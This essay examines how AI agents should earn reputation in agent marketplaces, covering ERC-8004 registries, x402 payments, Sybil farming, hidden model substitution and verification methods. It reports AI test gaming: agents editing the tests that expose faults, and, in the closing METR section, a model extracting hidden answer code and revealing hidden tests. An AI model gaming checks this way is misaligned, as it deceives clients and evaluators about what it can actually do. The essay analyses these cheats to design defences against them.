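# How an AI agent should earn a reputation, and how much one good act should count

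## What an AI agent's reputation is and what it is used for

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. It plans, uses other software and, increasingly, spends money. Its reputation is what others expect of it based on what it has done before. Online marketplaces have collected reputations for people since the 1990s, as eBay does with its seller ratings. Agents now need reputations too, because companies have begun to let their agents buy services from strangers' agents, with which they have no past dealings.

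An AI agent's "reputation" can mean either its record or its standing, and a designer has to keep the two apart. The *record* is the stored history of the agent's acts and of other parties' reports on them. *Standing* is what the record currently entitles the agent to, such as selection for a job, access to a system or a larger contract. Standing can change while the record stays the same. If a marketplace raises the requirement for jobs above $5,000 from fifty successful repairs to a hundred, an agent with sixty no longer qualifies for those jobs.

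Every agent has a *principal*, the person or organisation that runs it and can be held to account for it. A *rater* is anyone who reports on the agent's work, whether a client, another agent or a paid checker. Raters make mistakes and some lie, so *verified acts* matter a great deal. These are acts for which someone other than the agent and its allies has checked what was done and what resulted.

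### Informing a choice and disciplining conduct

A client who looks up an agent's record mostly wants to know whether the agent is any good. Quality varies between agents and is hard to judge from outside, because a sales page looks the same whether the agent repairs faulty code or merely alters the test that exposed the fault. When buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they offer everyone an average price, and the better sellers, whose work costs more to produce, tend to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. A record counters it by giving the client information about the agent's quality.

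A record also changes incentives. If a bad report this week would lose the principal a year of jobs, there is a reason not to cheat, even if every agent in the market is equally skilled and clients have nothing to learn about skill. The record then acts as discipline against moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when nobody can watch.

Informing and disciplining often go together, but a system good at one is not necessarily good at the other. A reputation may do only one of them at the start or end of an agent's working life. If an agent is on its last job before its principal closes the business, its record of two hundred sound repairs is still decent evidence of its skill, but the record no longer restrains anyone because there is no future income to lose. A new agent's empty record provides no information, but the prospect of a bad first report can still keep its principal careful,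 provided that the principal wants to stay in the market and cannot simply return under another name.

Software complicates both jobs. A human seller who gets a bad review feels the loss. A language model may or may not give any weight to next year's income while repairing a program, so discipline has to work largely through the principal, who picks the model, writes its instructions and decides how much testing to pay for. Information also goes stale faster. Singh (2026) notes in *What is ERC-8004?* that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, after which last month's feedback describes the old behaviour.

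### Agents that pay and rate one another

Until recently, an agent could not easily pay a stranger. Cards are poorly suited to small automatic payments because a flat fee can take up most of the payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a fee of $0.30 from Visa's schedule for certain supermarket debit purchases, which would leave only $0.01 of a $0.31 payment. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase released in May 2025, avoids this problem by building payment into the ordinary exchange between a program and a web server. In an example from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), an agent requests weather data from a server. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long been in the web's technical standards but unused, and quotes a price such as 0.01 USDC (a digital token that tracks the US dollar). The agent signs an authorisation to pay, and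 an intermediary called the facilitator passes it to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common.

According to Coinbase's *How it works*, the server checks the payment through the facilitator, does the work, collects the money and then hands over the result. The buyer therefore pays before it can inspect what it has bought, which hardly matters for a one-cent forecast but would matter a great deal for a large job.

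The protocol had handled about 130 million transactions by May 2026, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, had begun to govern it. But a settled payment proves only that money went from one wallet to another. The work may have been worthless, and the two wallets may even have the same owner, since, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out, a single operator may control many paying and receiving wallets.

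Whom to pay in the first place is the concern of ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the first version in August 2025. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, date its launch on Ethereum to 29 January 2026 and describe its three registries:

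- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that has an owner and can change hands. The token carries a link to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry holds feedback. A client posts a number, which can be negative, with up to two labels for what the number measures, such as uptime or success rate. The agent's owner and operators cannot rate their own agent. A client can revoke its feedback, but the revoked entry stays visible, and anyone may attach a reply.
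- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of particular pieces of work. A validator might run the job again with its own money at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof that a certain model produced the output.

The ledger itself holds little of this information. It keeps pointers to the descriptions and the fuller feedback files, which are stored elsewhere. A feedback file can name the task and include proof of an x402 payment, though the proof is optional.

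Singh reported in a September 2026 guide from Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, that the identity and reputation registries were running on more than twenty networks, but the developers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it. This gap is awkward because validation is the part of the design that comes closest to verifying an act, and for now anyone who wants it has to arrange it through a separate provider.

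The standard also deliberately leaves several matters to others. It doesn't handle payments. It also produces no official score because, as Singh recounts, people in early discussions of the proposal feared that a single number would invite gaming and monopoly, so each user of the registry has to decide how to weigh the entries. Punishing a dishonest validator is up to whichever scheme the validator works under. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* concedes that one party using many names can still inflate a rating, and expects other services to emerge that rate the reviewers. It calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis, but doesn't specify where to draw the lines between those cases.

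Registration counts are a poor guide to how much of an economy exists here. Xiong and colleagues counted over 170,000 registered agents on three networks by 13 May 2026, but most were placeholders, and fabricating a reputation cost cents. The live counter on ASPERN, a tracking site, shows about 941,000 registrations, 22% of which have a readable description. According to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, agents rarely rate one another, and most feedback comes from ordinary wallets.

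### Earned, bought and assigned standing

Suppose an agent completes forty small repairs, the client's own tests confirm each one, and the agent is then offered a $500 job. That agent has *earned* its standing. Earned standing depends on conduct, so it is open to a principal with no money or name, and an agent that gets worse can lose it as the record grows. But earning it takes time, and someone has to give the agent its first jobs without a record to judge it by. A patient cheat can also build a good record by completing forty small repairs.

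*Bought* standing comes from money. With a *stake*, for example, the principal deposits $2,000 and forfeits it if a client proves misconduct. In return, the agent may take jobs of up to $2,000 from its first day. The stake gives the client a fund to claim against and the principal something to lose, and nobody has to wait for a history to build up. An entry fee does less, since the money is gone whatever the agent does afterwards, but it does make entering a thousand times expensive. Neither payment gives the client any evidence about the quality of the repairs.

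Buying a whole account is harder to defend. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and Singh warns that an owner can therefore sell an old identity with a clean history, along with its reputation. Ordinary businesses are also sold with their good names, and the prospect of a sale gives an owner another reason to build a good name. But a client who relies on a sold account's record may be relying on the conduct of someone who has left.

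Standing is *assigned* when a third party confers it. A marketplace might admit an agent because an inspector has certified it, a well-known developer built it, or an established agent sponsors it. Ethereum's draft *ERC-8126* describes providers who check the security of a registered agent's network address and the history of its wallet. Another Ethereum draft lets one party vouch for another and later withdraw the endorsement.

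Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues from the user's side for assigning reputations to agents. The example is OpenClaw, a popular assistant to which people give access to their messages and files. Researchers who examined add-ons for it and for similar agents classed between 12% and 20% as malicious. Riley argues that if no filter can catch every harmful program, the alternative is to list the ones that deserve trust, with institutions vetting the software and the company behind it so that ordinary users don't have to. Riley runs an organisation that maintains such a registry, and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still strong where a first failure would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Few people would want an agent to build its record by trial and error on their bank account. Its weaknesses are that a certificate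 describes the agent on the day of the inspection, and that whoever issues certificates decides who can compete.

A marketplace where agents earn reputation only through verified conduct can still use stakes and certificates. A stake can cover a client's loss, and a certificate can establish who the agent's principal is, but neither counts as a good act.

### Ways to cheat a record

*Sybil identities* are multiple identities that one party secretly runs, which lets its agents hire and praise one another. *Farming* means doing easy good acts, or staging them, to gain standing that the farmer intends to misuse or sell. In an *identity reset*, known in the literature as whitewashing, an agent with a damaged reputation drops its identity and returns as a newcomer.

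The *imitator* is an agent that behaves well only until it can gain more by betrayal. Its early work is real and its clients' reports are true, so checking past jobs more strictly does not expose it. A designer has to ask instead what the agent stands to gain from betrayal.

### The repair market

In a hypothetical marketplace, clients post software-repair jobs worth between $20 and $20,000, and AI agents bid for them. An agent might correct a date that displays wrongly on a web page for $20, or trace a fault in a company's payment system for $20,000. The second job requires the source code and perhaps access to live customer data. After each job, a rater reports on the result, and the marketplace keeps the record.

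Two principals register on the same morning. One, the honest newcomer, is a two-person firm whose agent repairs code well, but it has no history, no known name and little money for a stake. The other, the farmer, registers fifty agents and, under other names, fifty clients. Both want the $20,000 jobs, the newcomer for the pay and the farmer for the chance to copy customer data and disappear, which takes only one job.

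A month later, the honest newcomer's agent and the farmer's best agent each have forty good reports from $20 jobs, or $800 of work. But the farmer also controlled the clients, so the $800 moved between the farmer's own wallets, and the farmer lost only the fees that the marketplace and payment network charged. A new client comparing the two records sees forty successes and no complaints in each. If forty good reports qualify an agent for a $20,000 job, the farmer's agent qualifies too, but if nothing an unknown agent does can qualify it, the honest newcomer's agent will never get such a job.

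How much one good act should count is therefore two questions. The first is how much a correct $20 repair, as evidence, should raise a client's confidence in the agent. The second is how much more money or access the agent may be trusted with as a result. A repair can be excellent evidence that an agent handles date faults without justifying any step towards a payment system. Each later step of the design considers both newcomers, judging a rule by what it costs the farmer and how long it keeps the honest newcomer waiting.

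## Deciding what the record belongs to

A client who reads that an agent has completed forty sound repairs may ask what did the work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside two layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model, while the scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. An agent that sells repairs also has its principal's instructions and a set of cryptographic keys, the secret codes it uses to sign messages and spend money. Any of these, or the principal, can change while the agent's name in the marketplace stays the same.

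Changing an agent's key doesn't affect how well it repairs code. Changing its model can transform that skill, but doesn't affect whether the principal refunds a client after a failed job. What the record belongs to therefore determines what it can predict and whom the marketplace can punish.

### Key, model, configuration or principal

The simplest choice is to attach the record to a key or a token, as ERC-8004 does. The token's owner can edit the agent's registration file. The specification requires the file to contain a name and a description but has no set field for the model, so an owner can keep an agent's name and replace the program behind it. Past conduct predicts future conduct only if the owner hasn't changed the program. This approach does protect the principal's privacy, and anyone can join without showing a passport or a company registration.

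A bare key is weakest as a basis for punishment. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning from its good name or betray its clients once and start again. Betrayal is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the sum of the income lost by starting again, the direct cost of returning and any stake forfeited. If a principal could take $12,000 in one betrayal, its current name would earn $9,000 more than a new one before the new one caught up, and a new name cost $5, then the principal would come out $2,995 ahead without a stake. Removing that profit would take a stake of at least $2,995. If the marketplace knew who the principal was and could refuse to readmit it, the principal would lose all its future income there.

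Attaching the record to a model version instead would let agents pool their evidence. If two hundred agents in the repair market run the same model, their combined results soon show how good it is at date faults, and an agent that adopts it later starts with some evidence in its favour. But the combined results reveal little about any one agent, because one principal may tell the model to test every repair and another may tell it to finish as fast as possible. A careless principal would also do little harm to its own reputation, because it shares that reputation with 199 others. And little-used models would be at a disadvantage however good they were.

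A record should predict best if it belongs to the whole configuration (the model with its instructions, tools and memory), since that is what did the work. A marketplace can identify a configuration without reading it if the principal submits a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one character does. This protects trade secrets, but an agent that saves a note after each job would have a new configuration each time, and would never build up a record longer than one job. A principal also can't hash a model it rents over the internet, because it doesn't have the files. Another problem is that a marketplace can't collect a fine from a configuration.

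The remaining option is to attach the record to the principal, who can pay a penalty and who remains the same when the agent is updated. A principal's history is good evidence of how it treats clients and how much testing it pays for, but weaker evidence of what a particular agent can do. A firm could earn a good reputation with an excellent date-fixing agent, then use that reputation to win trust for an untested agent that works on payment systems. This option also gives up the most privacy and excludes anyone who cannot or will not be identified.

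No single holder is sufficient for the record, so several proposals tie them together. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should bind the operator, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose BAID, a scheme that binds a responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. They point out that older reputation systems such as EigenTrust, built for file-sharing networks, assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address what happens when an agent's code is replaced. Their evidence for BAID so far comes from a prototype, which they used to measure how much work the checks add.

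In the repair market, a practical approach is to store the principal, the declared configuration and the key used to sign for the work with every job. Clients can then judge skill by the jobs the current configuration has done, and the risk of being cheated by everything the principal has done under any name.

### When someone replaces the model

A principal with a well-regarded agent can save money by swapping an expensive model for a cheap one. Many agents run on rented models, so the provider can also make a swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider may covertly serve a different model from the one it bills for, to cut costs or because the requested model is overloaded.

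A large drop in quality will show up in the record, but a modest one may not. If an agent does forty jobs a month and its success rate falls from 95% to 90%, clients will see about four failures a month instead of two, an increase that could easily be bad luck. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the model directly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined resellers that offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 endpoints, the addresses programs use to call a model, from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those typical of the genuine model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Three resellers are too few to represent the whole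 market, and a failed fingerprint test doesn't prove which model answered. A pass is also inconclusive, because the reseller may switch models the following week.

Repeated testing therefore has to be cheap and hard for the supplier to recognise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model asked for an obscure number may give the same wrong answer every time, while other models give different ones. The auditor uses the genuine model to collect such questions, then sends them to the endpoint being checked. In trials on 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 swaps to a model that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of a genuine model against itself. In the field it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Once the questions are ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, which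 is too much to spend on every $20 repair but affordable as a random check.

Model substitution is harder to detect in long jobs. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied a reseller that answers the first four turns of a conversation with the genuine model and the rest with a cheap one. Each request resends the whole conversation, so later turns cost more, and switching cuts the bill for an eight-turn conversation by 52–61%. The substitute also picks up the style of the earlier text. A text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the cheaper Claude Haiku took over.

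False alarms are just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to punish substitution. Tests that Tian calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and the genuine Gemma, a Google model, in all of them. Tian therefore proposes sending the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checking whether the suspect's reply stands out from the others. On two commercial models, this caught 81% of substituted sessions after four audited turns, with false alarms in 5.6% of honest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the false alarms that arise when honest suppliers adjust settings such as the randomness of the output. These adjustments tend to shift all the answers together, so the test looks for individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model.

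These tests work only if the auditor can question the model, but a repair agent may hand over only finished code. A marketplace could list only agents that give auditors access. Otherwise it would have to rely on the agent's behaviour. Tian cites two recent methods that do this, one based on which tools an agent calls and the other on the actions of coding agents. Where a principal runs its own model, secure hardware that attests to the software running on it could provide more direct evidence.

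### Carrying a record across an update

Most changes of model are honest attempts to improve. Suppose the newcomer's agent has 200 verified successes and 10 failures when its principal declares a move to a newer model. Wiping the record would penalise the principal for upgrading, and keeping all of it would credit the new model with work it never did. The marketplace can instead carry over a fraction of the record. At one tenth, the 200 successes count as 20 and the 10 failures as 1. The success rate stays the same, but new results will change it faster because it now rests on the equivalent of 21 jobs instead of 210.

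What should set the fraction is how well results from before an update predict results after it. A marketplace can measure this from agents that have already made a similar change, or by giving the old and new versions the same set of fresh test repairs. Let τ be the typical change in success rate (its standard deviation), and assume that updates raise the rate as often as they lower it. A record of *n* jobs with success rate *p* is then worth roughly this many jobs under the new model:

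*n* / (1 + *n*τ² / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

The formula combines the error from luck in a limited run of jobs with the error from the change the update brings. For the newcomer's 210 jobs, keeping one tenth of the record's value is about right if updates typically move the success rate by 4.4 percentage points. If they move it by only one point, the record keeps more than two thirds of its value.

But a flat fraction is too generous to long records. An agent with 2,100 jobs and the same success rate would carry 210 of them forward at one tenth, but the formula gives about 23 when the typical change is 4.4 points. More repairs by the old model can't show how the new one differs from it. A designer who wants a simple rule should therefore combine the fraction with a cap.

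The discount should apply only to evidence of skill. If the principal has always paid its refunds, a new model is no reason to doubt that it will continue to. Serious misconduct should also stay on the principal's record in full. Otherwise, a principal could cheat a client and then install an update to make the offence count only a tenth as much.

Keeping the old agent's memory might justify a larger fraction, and *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) gives some support for this. When a larger Qwen model inherited the history of a much smaller one, its reasoning in shopping and travel-planning tasks shifted towards the smaller model's, and it checked its own work less. The shifts were weaker in web search, and the study doesn't establish that they caused the accompanying changes in performance. Inherited habits can also be bad, so a designer should test the new model with the old memory before giving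 any credit for continuity.

If the marketplace took nine tenths off at every update, two small updates in a month would reduce 200 successes to 2. It is better to set the discount for each job by comparing the agent's present configuration with the one that did the job than to multiply the fractions from successive updates.

A severe discount also gives principals a reason to hide their updates. A principal that declares an update keeps 20 of its 200 successes, while one that hides it keeps all 200 unless an audit catches it. If an audit catches 81% of hidden updates and anyone caught loses their whole record, a principal that hides an update keeps 38 successes on average, which is still more than 20. A second, independent audit lowers that average to about 7. The marketplace therefore needs either repeated audits or a penalty that also applies to the principal's other agents.

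### Selling a good name

Ethereum's first draft of ERC-8004 tied each agent to a web domain and an address, and listed token ownership and transfer only as a possible future direction. Identities are now tokens that can be sold, though the blockchain at least records the transfer in an ordinary sale. Xiong and colleagues note that the transfer also clears the agent's payment address, so the buyer has to set a new one.

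Other sales leave no such trace. Another Ethereum draft lets the owner of a different token, such as a collectible character, control an agent's identity. If the owner sells that token, the buyer gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record doesn't change. A seller can also hand over the private key or sell the company that holds it. The remaining signs are indirect, such as a new network address or the agent suddenly seeking much larger jobs.

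Hidden sales are dangerous because a good name can be worth more to a dishonest buyer than to an honest one. A name with 200 good repairs is worth perhaps $3,000 to the honest newcomer, which is the extra income it would bring while the firm built up its own record. The farmer wants the name for a single job, but if the customer data from that job would fetch $10,000, the farmer can easily outbid the newcomer.

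*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would make identity tokens non-transferable. This would end open sales, but owners could still hand over a key privately. It would also make it harder for the owner of a good repair business to sell it and retire. A marketplace could instead allow declared sales and treat them as a change of principal. If the configuration stays the same after the sale, the record still counts as evidence of skill, but the buyer's history replaces the seller's as evidence of honesty. An undeclared sale would forfeit both kinds of evidence. Declaring a sale will lower the price of a good reputation and so weaken an owner's incentive to build one for resale, but that seems a small loss compared with letting owners sell their clients' trust.

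### Copies that share or split a record

A human repairer can do only so many jobs at once, but a principal can start fifty copies of an agent in a minute and run them all under one name. Pooling the copies' results gives a better estimate of their skill sooner, since identical copies should perform alike. But if all fifty take $500 jobs at the same time, $25,000 of clients' money is at risk, and an imitator could betray every client before the first one complained. Any limit on what clients may lose through an agent therefore has to cover all its copies combined.

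Splitting copies between names misleads clients in a different way. Suppose a principal registers fifty identical agents under separate names, each with a true success rate of 95%, and each does ten jobs. About thirty will have a perfect record by luck alone. The principal drops the other twenty and advertises thirty agents that have never failed. Every report accurately describes a real job, but all the failures are recorded under the abandoned names. Pooling results from identical configurations that belong to the same principal, including those under abandoned names, fixes this.

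To do that, the marketplace has to know which names belong together, and wallet addresses are a poor guide. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two patterns in ERC-8004 registrations, "many wallets, one agent" and "one wallet, many agents", which defeat different countermeasures. A cap on registrations per wallet would hinder a farmer who uses one wallet, but not one who opens a new wallet for each registration. The cap could also restrict innocent users. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot had received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. They recommend limiting influence on ratings by principal instead of by address, which also requires a way to identify the principal.

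An agent can also split its record by registering on several blockchains. The links between its registrations are the agent's own unverified claims. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different chains. A client who checks only one chain may miss failures on another.

### Accountable principals and pseudonymous agents

Whether a marketplace can insist on knowing the principal depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The repair market has agreed rules, so it can require identification for entry. Nobody can require it on the open internet. The framework lists standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

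The Regulated Agent Mandate Standard, a draft that Ethereum developers are discussing, would build accountability into payments. A verified principal would grant an agent authority limited in scope, time and money, and a regulated token would check that the grant is valid before letting the agent make a transfer. The check establishes that someone answerable authorised the agent to spend, but not whether the agent repairs code well.

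There is a serious case for letting agents work under pseudonyms. A company may not want competitors to learn from its agent's public record which of its systems keep breaking. A capable developer may live in a country that the marketplace's identity checker does not serve. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed BAID, add that networks of agents on people's own devices can protect privacy and avoid a single point of failure, whereas a central registry may become a bottleneck. But a client cheated by a nameless supplier has nobody to pursue. In the audit of model resellers, Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services and found that individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing.

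Much of this conflict goes away if the public and the marketplace see different information. An identity checker can verify the principal, confirm to the marketplace that the principal is not a banned party under a new name, and show clients only a pseudonym. If a client later proves misconduct, the checker discloses who was responsible. Everyone has to trust the checker, and a leak from its files would expose every principal.

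Principals who refuse even that can still offer a stake. Gatta and colleagues find that stakes can deter betrayal but may also make honest operation more expensive. That expense falls hardest on newcomers with little money, as would a high charge for each new name. A marketplace that admits fully anonymous agents can let them build a record tied only to their key, and limit them to jobs where the stake would cover the client's whole loss.

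## Deciding which acts count as verified

Once a marketplace has settled whose record it is keeping, it has to decide what may go into it. Suppose an entry credits an agent with correcting a wrongly displayed date for $20. Someone checking that entry could try to establish four things:

- *Occurrence*: a real client wanted the repair, and someone delivered it.
- *Authorship*: the agent named in the record did the work, using the configuration its principal declared.
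- *Result*: the date now displays correctly, and the repair broke nothing else.
- *Means*: the agent stayed within its permissions. It didn't, for example, edit the test that exposed the fault or copy customer data along the way.

Checking whether an act happened, who did it, how they did it, or what resulted often leaves the other three unsettled. A perfect repair may be a subcontractor's work, and an agent can do a job itself but do it badly. To count as verified, an act needs independent evidence showing at least that it happened and what resulted. But the marketplace may still credit the wrong agent if it has no evidence of who did the work, or reward an agent that cheated if it has no evidence of how the work was done.

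### What each method can establish

Only a human audit comes close to covering all four, and it costs too much for most jobs.

| Method | Occurrence | Authorship | Result | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment receipt | Of a payment | Wallet only | No | No |
| Client report | If the client is independent | No | As far as the client can judge | Rarely |
| Automated tests | Of a delivery | No | What the tests cover | No |
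| Repeat execution | Partly | Partly | Whether it can be reproduced | No |
| Hardware attestation | Of a program run | Software only | No | Partly |
| Cryptographic proof | Of a computation | Model only | No | No |
| Paid evaluator with escrow | Yes | Wallet only | If the evaluator is competent | Only with access to logs |
| Human audit | Yes | Partly | Yes | If the logs are complete |

A *payment receipt* costs almost nothing, because the payment network produces it anyway, but the payment is easy to stage. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who pays only network fees to move money between its own wallets but loses whatever it sends to an honest outsider. A receipt is therefore weak evidence unless the client is independent of the agent. It also may not identify the agent. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 pieces of feedback that cited an x402 payment, and in 668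 cases the money had gone to the same shared escrow contract. That contract later pays whoever did the work, at an address that can differ from the agent's registered wallet.

A *client report* takes a minute to write, and nobody can better judge whether the work was useful. But a client who can't read code will see only that the date looks right. Clients can also lie to help a friend's agent or hurt a competitor's.

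*Automated tests* are easy to repeat and don't depend on anyone's opinion. The marketplace has to run them itself, since an agent that reports its own test results can invent them. Tests also miss any fault their writer didn't think of. An agent may learn to pass a familiar set of tests without being able to do the wider job. For this reason, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), who propose a reputation system for software agents called *AgentReputation*, recommend generating new test tasks.

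In *repeat execution*, a validator runs the job again and compares the results. This works well for a calculation with one right answer, but a language model may repair the same software fault differently each time, so a mismatch proves little. Redoing the job also roughly doubles the work. Applying the delivered repair to a clean copy of the client's software and running the tests there takes less work, and it also exposes an agent that edited the tests.

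*Hardware attestation* and *cryptographic proof* mainly verify which model did the work. With attestation, a protected part of a processor signs a statement of which program the processor ran. With cryptographic proof, anyone can confirm mathematically that a particular model produced an output. Either method could catch a principal who has quietly switched to a cheaper model, but neither can show that a repair works, because the right model can still write bad code. Attestation also requires suitable hardware and trust in its maker. Proofs add a lot of computation, which Chishti and colleagues list among the unsolved problems, and a proof about the model doesn't cover what the agent did with its tools.

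A *human auditor* can read the agent's logs, see which files it opened, and judge how it did the work as well as the result. If an engineer charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour, the audit costs $50, more than twice the price of the $20 repair. Experts also disagree with one another, and a company may refuse to show its code to an outsider.

### Evaluators and one-cent payments

A marketplace can also hold the client's money until a paid evaluator approves the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, describes how this would work. The client deposits the price in escrow, and the agent submits its work. Only the evaluator can mark the job as completed, which releases the payment. If the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires, the client gets the money back.

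The evaluator's fee can make small jobs impractical to verify. Ramji and colleagues, at the research arm of the payments company Circle, collected data on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026. The median payment was $0.01, while evaluators' fees and minimums can be as high as $1.00. Verifying a one-cent weather forecast could therefore cost a hundred times as much as the forecast itself. The same $1.00 fee would add 5% to the price of a $20 repair and a negligible amount to a $20,000 one.

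Changing how evaluators charge doesn't do much to make very small jobs affordable to check. A 5% fee on a one-cent job is a twentieth of a cent, which is too little to pay for a careful check. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8183*, one evaluator project reported replacing its percentage fee with a fixed one for small jobs in its test version. This makes the evaluator's income more predictable but can make evaluation too expensive for the smallest jobs. Evaluators can afford to check very small acts only in batches or by sampling.

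Evaluators can also be corrupt. A principal could open a wallet, call it an evaluator and approve its own agent's work. Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion proposes that new evaluators serve a waiting period and post a minimum stake, which they would forfeit for bad judgements, and that evaluators be assigned semi-randomly so that clients can't pick a friend. The contributor acknowledges that the stake deters corruption only if the evaluator would lose more than it could gain. Mistakes also need a remedy. A developer proposing an add-on to the standard complains in the same discussion that an evaluator's wrongful rejection is final, and suggests letting two out of three reviewers settle a dispute. Using the extra reviewers only for disputed jobs would keep the cost down.

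### A registry of feedback without evidence

When a record accepts feedback from anyone without checking it, a small number of addresses can leave a large amount of feedback, as the early history of ERC-8004 shows. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and piece of feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registries' launch on each network to 13 May 2026. By then, fewer than 4,000 addresses had left about 155,000 pieces of feedback across the three networks.

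The study sets four conditions for a usable score, and ERC-8004's average scores failed all of them. The entries behind the score must measure the same thing on the same scale. Each entry must reflect a real interaction. No one must be able to move the score at will with a few hostile entries, and manipulating it must cost more than the manipulator could gain.

On scale, some reviewers using the label "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, while hundreds of entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number, so a single extreme entry can drag a score wherever its author wants. The study's figures bear on the other two conditions:

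| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

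Reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked how many reviewers on Base had ever sent USDC by the method that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. The test was generous because it counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent they had rated.

A claimed payment proof turned out to be weak evidence that feedback was genuine. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback that claimed a proof and the same share of the feedback with no evidence. Nobody checks the proof field, so a reviewer can type anything into it. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the payment went to the rated agent's wallet before the feedback appeared. That would stop invented receipts, but the farmer in the repair market would still pass because it really did pay its own agents.

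A new wallet needs some currency to pay network fees, and someone has to send it. The study therefore traced each reviewer's wallet back to its earliest funder and flagged reviewers that shared one, even if their wallets were on different networks. In one flagged group, an operator on Base had funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100, spread over ten agents, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

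Removing the flagged feedback left most rated agents on BSC and Base with no feedback. Among agents that still had some, the flagged feedback had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BSC, so coordinated feedback doesn't always raise scores.

Manipulation was also cheap compared with what agents had been paid. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of moving a score. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because past income doesn't measure what a cheat could gain from a better score. The researchers didn't try to show that manipulated scores had caused anyone a loss.

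A shared funder also doesn't prove that reviewers are Sybils. Honest reviewers could look connected if a platform paid their first fees or if they withdrew money from the same exchange. The study excluded smart contracts as funders but describes no similar filter for exchange wallets, so the flagged shares may be too high. They may also be too low, since a careful farmer can fund each wallet separately. Some reviewers only test whether an agent's address responds, which doesn't require a purchase. The scores are still unreliable, because the missing payment proofs and the cost of posting feedback don't depend on which reviewers are Sybils.

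### When a pass hides misconduct

A marketplace that fixes all of this and runs its own tests on every repair can still reward cheating if it looks only at results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

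METR (2026) considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. One model it tested extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to a task. In other tasks, the model added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests' contents. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

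METR doesn't regard either figure as a robust measurement. Even the lower one has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the gap between the figures shows how much a result can depend on whether cheating counts as success. A client relying on a pass rate that counted it would have badly overestimated what the model could do without cheating.

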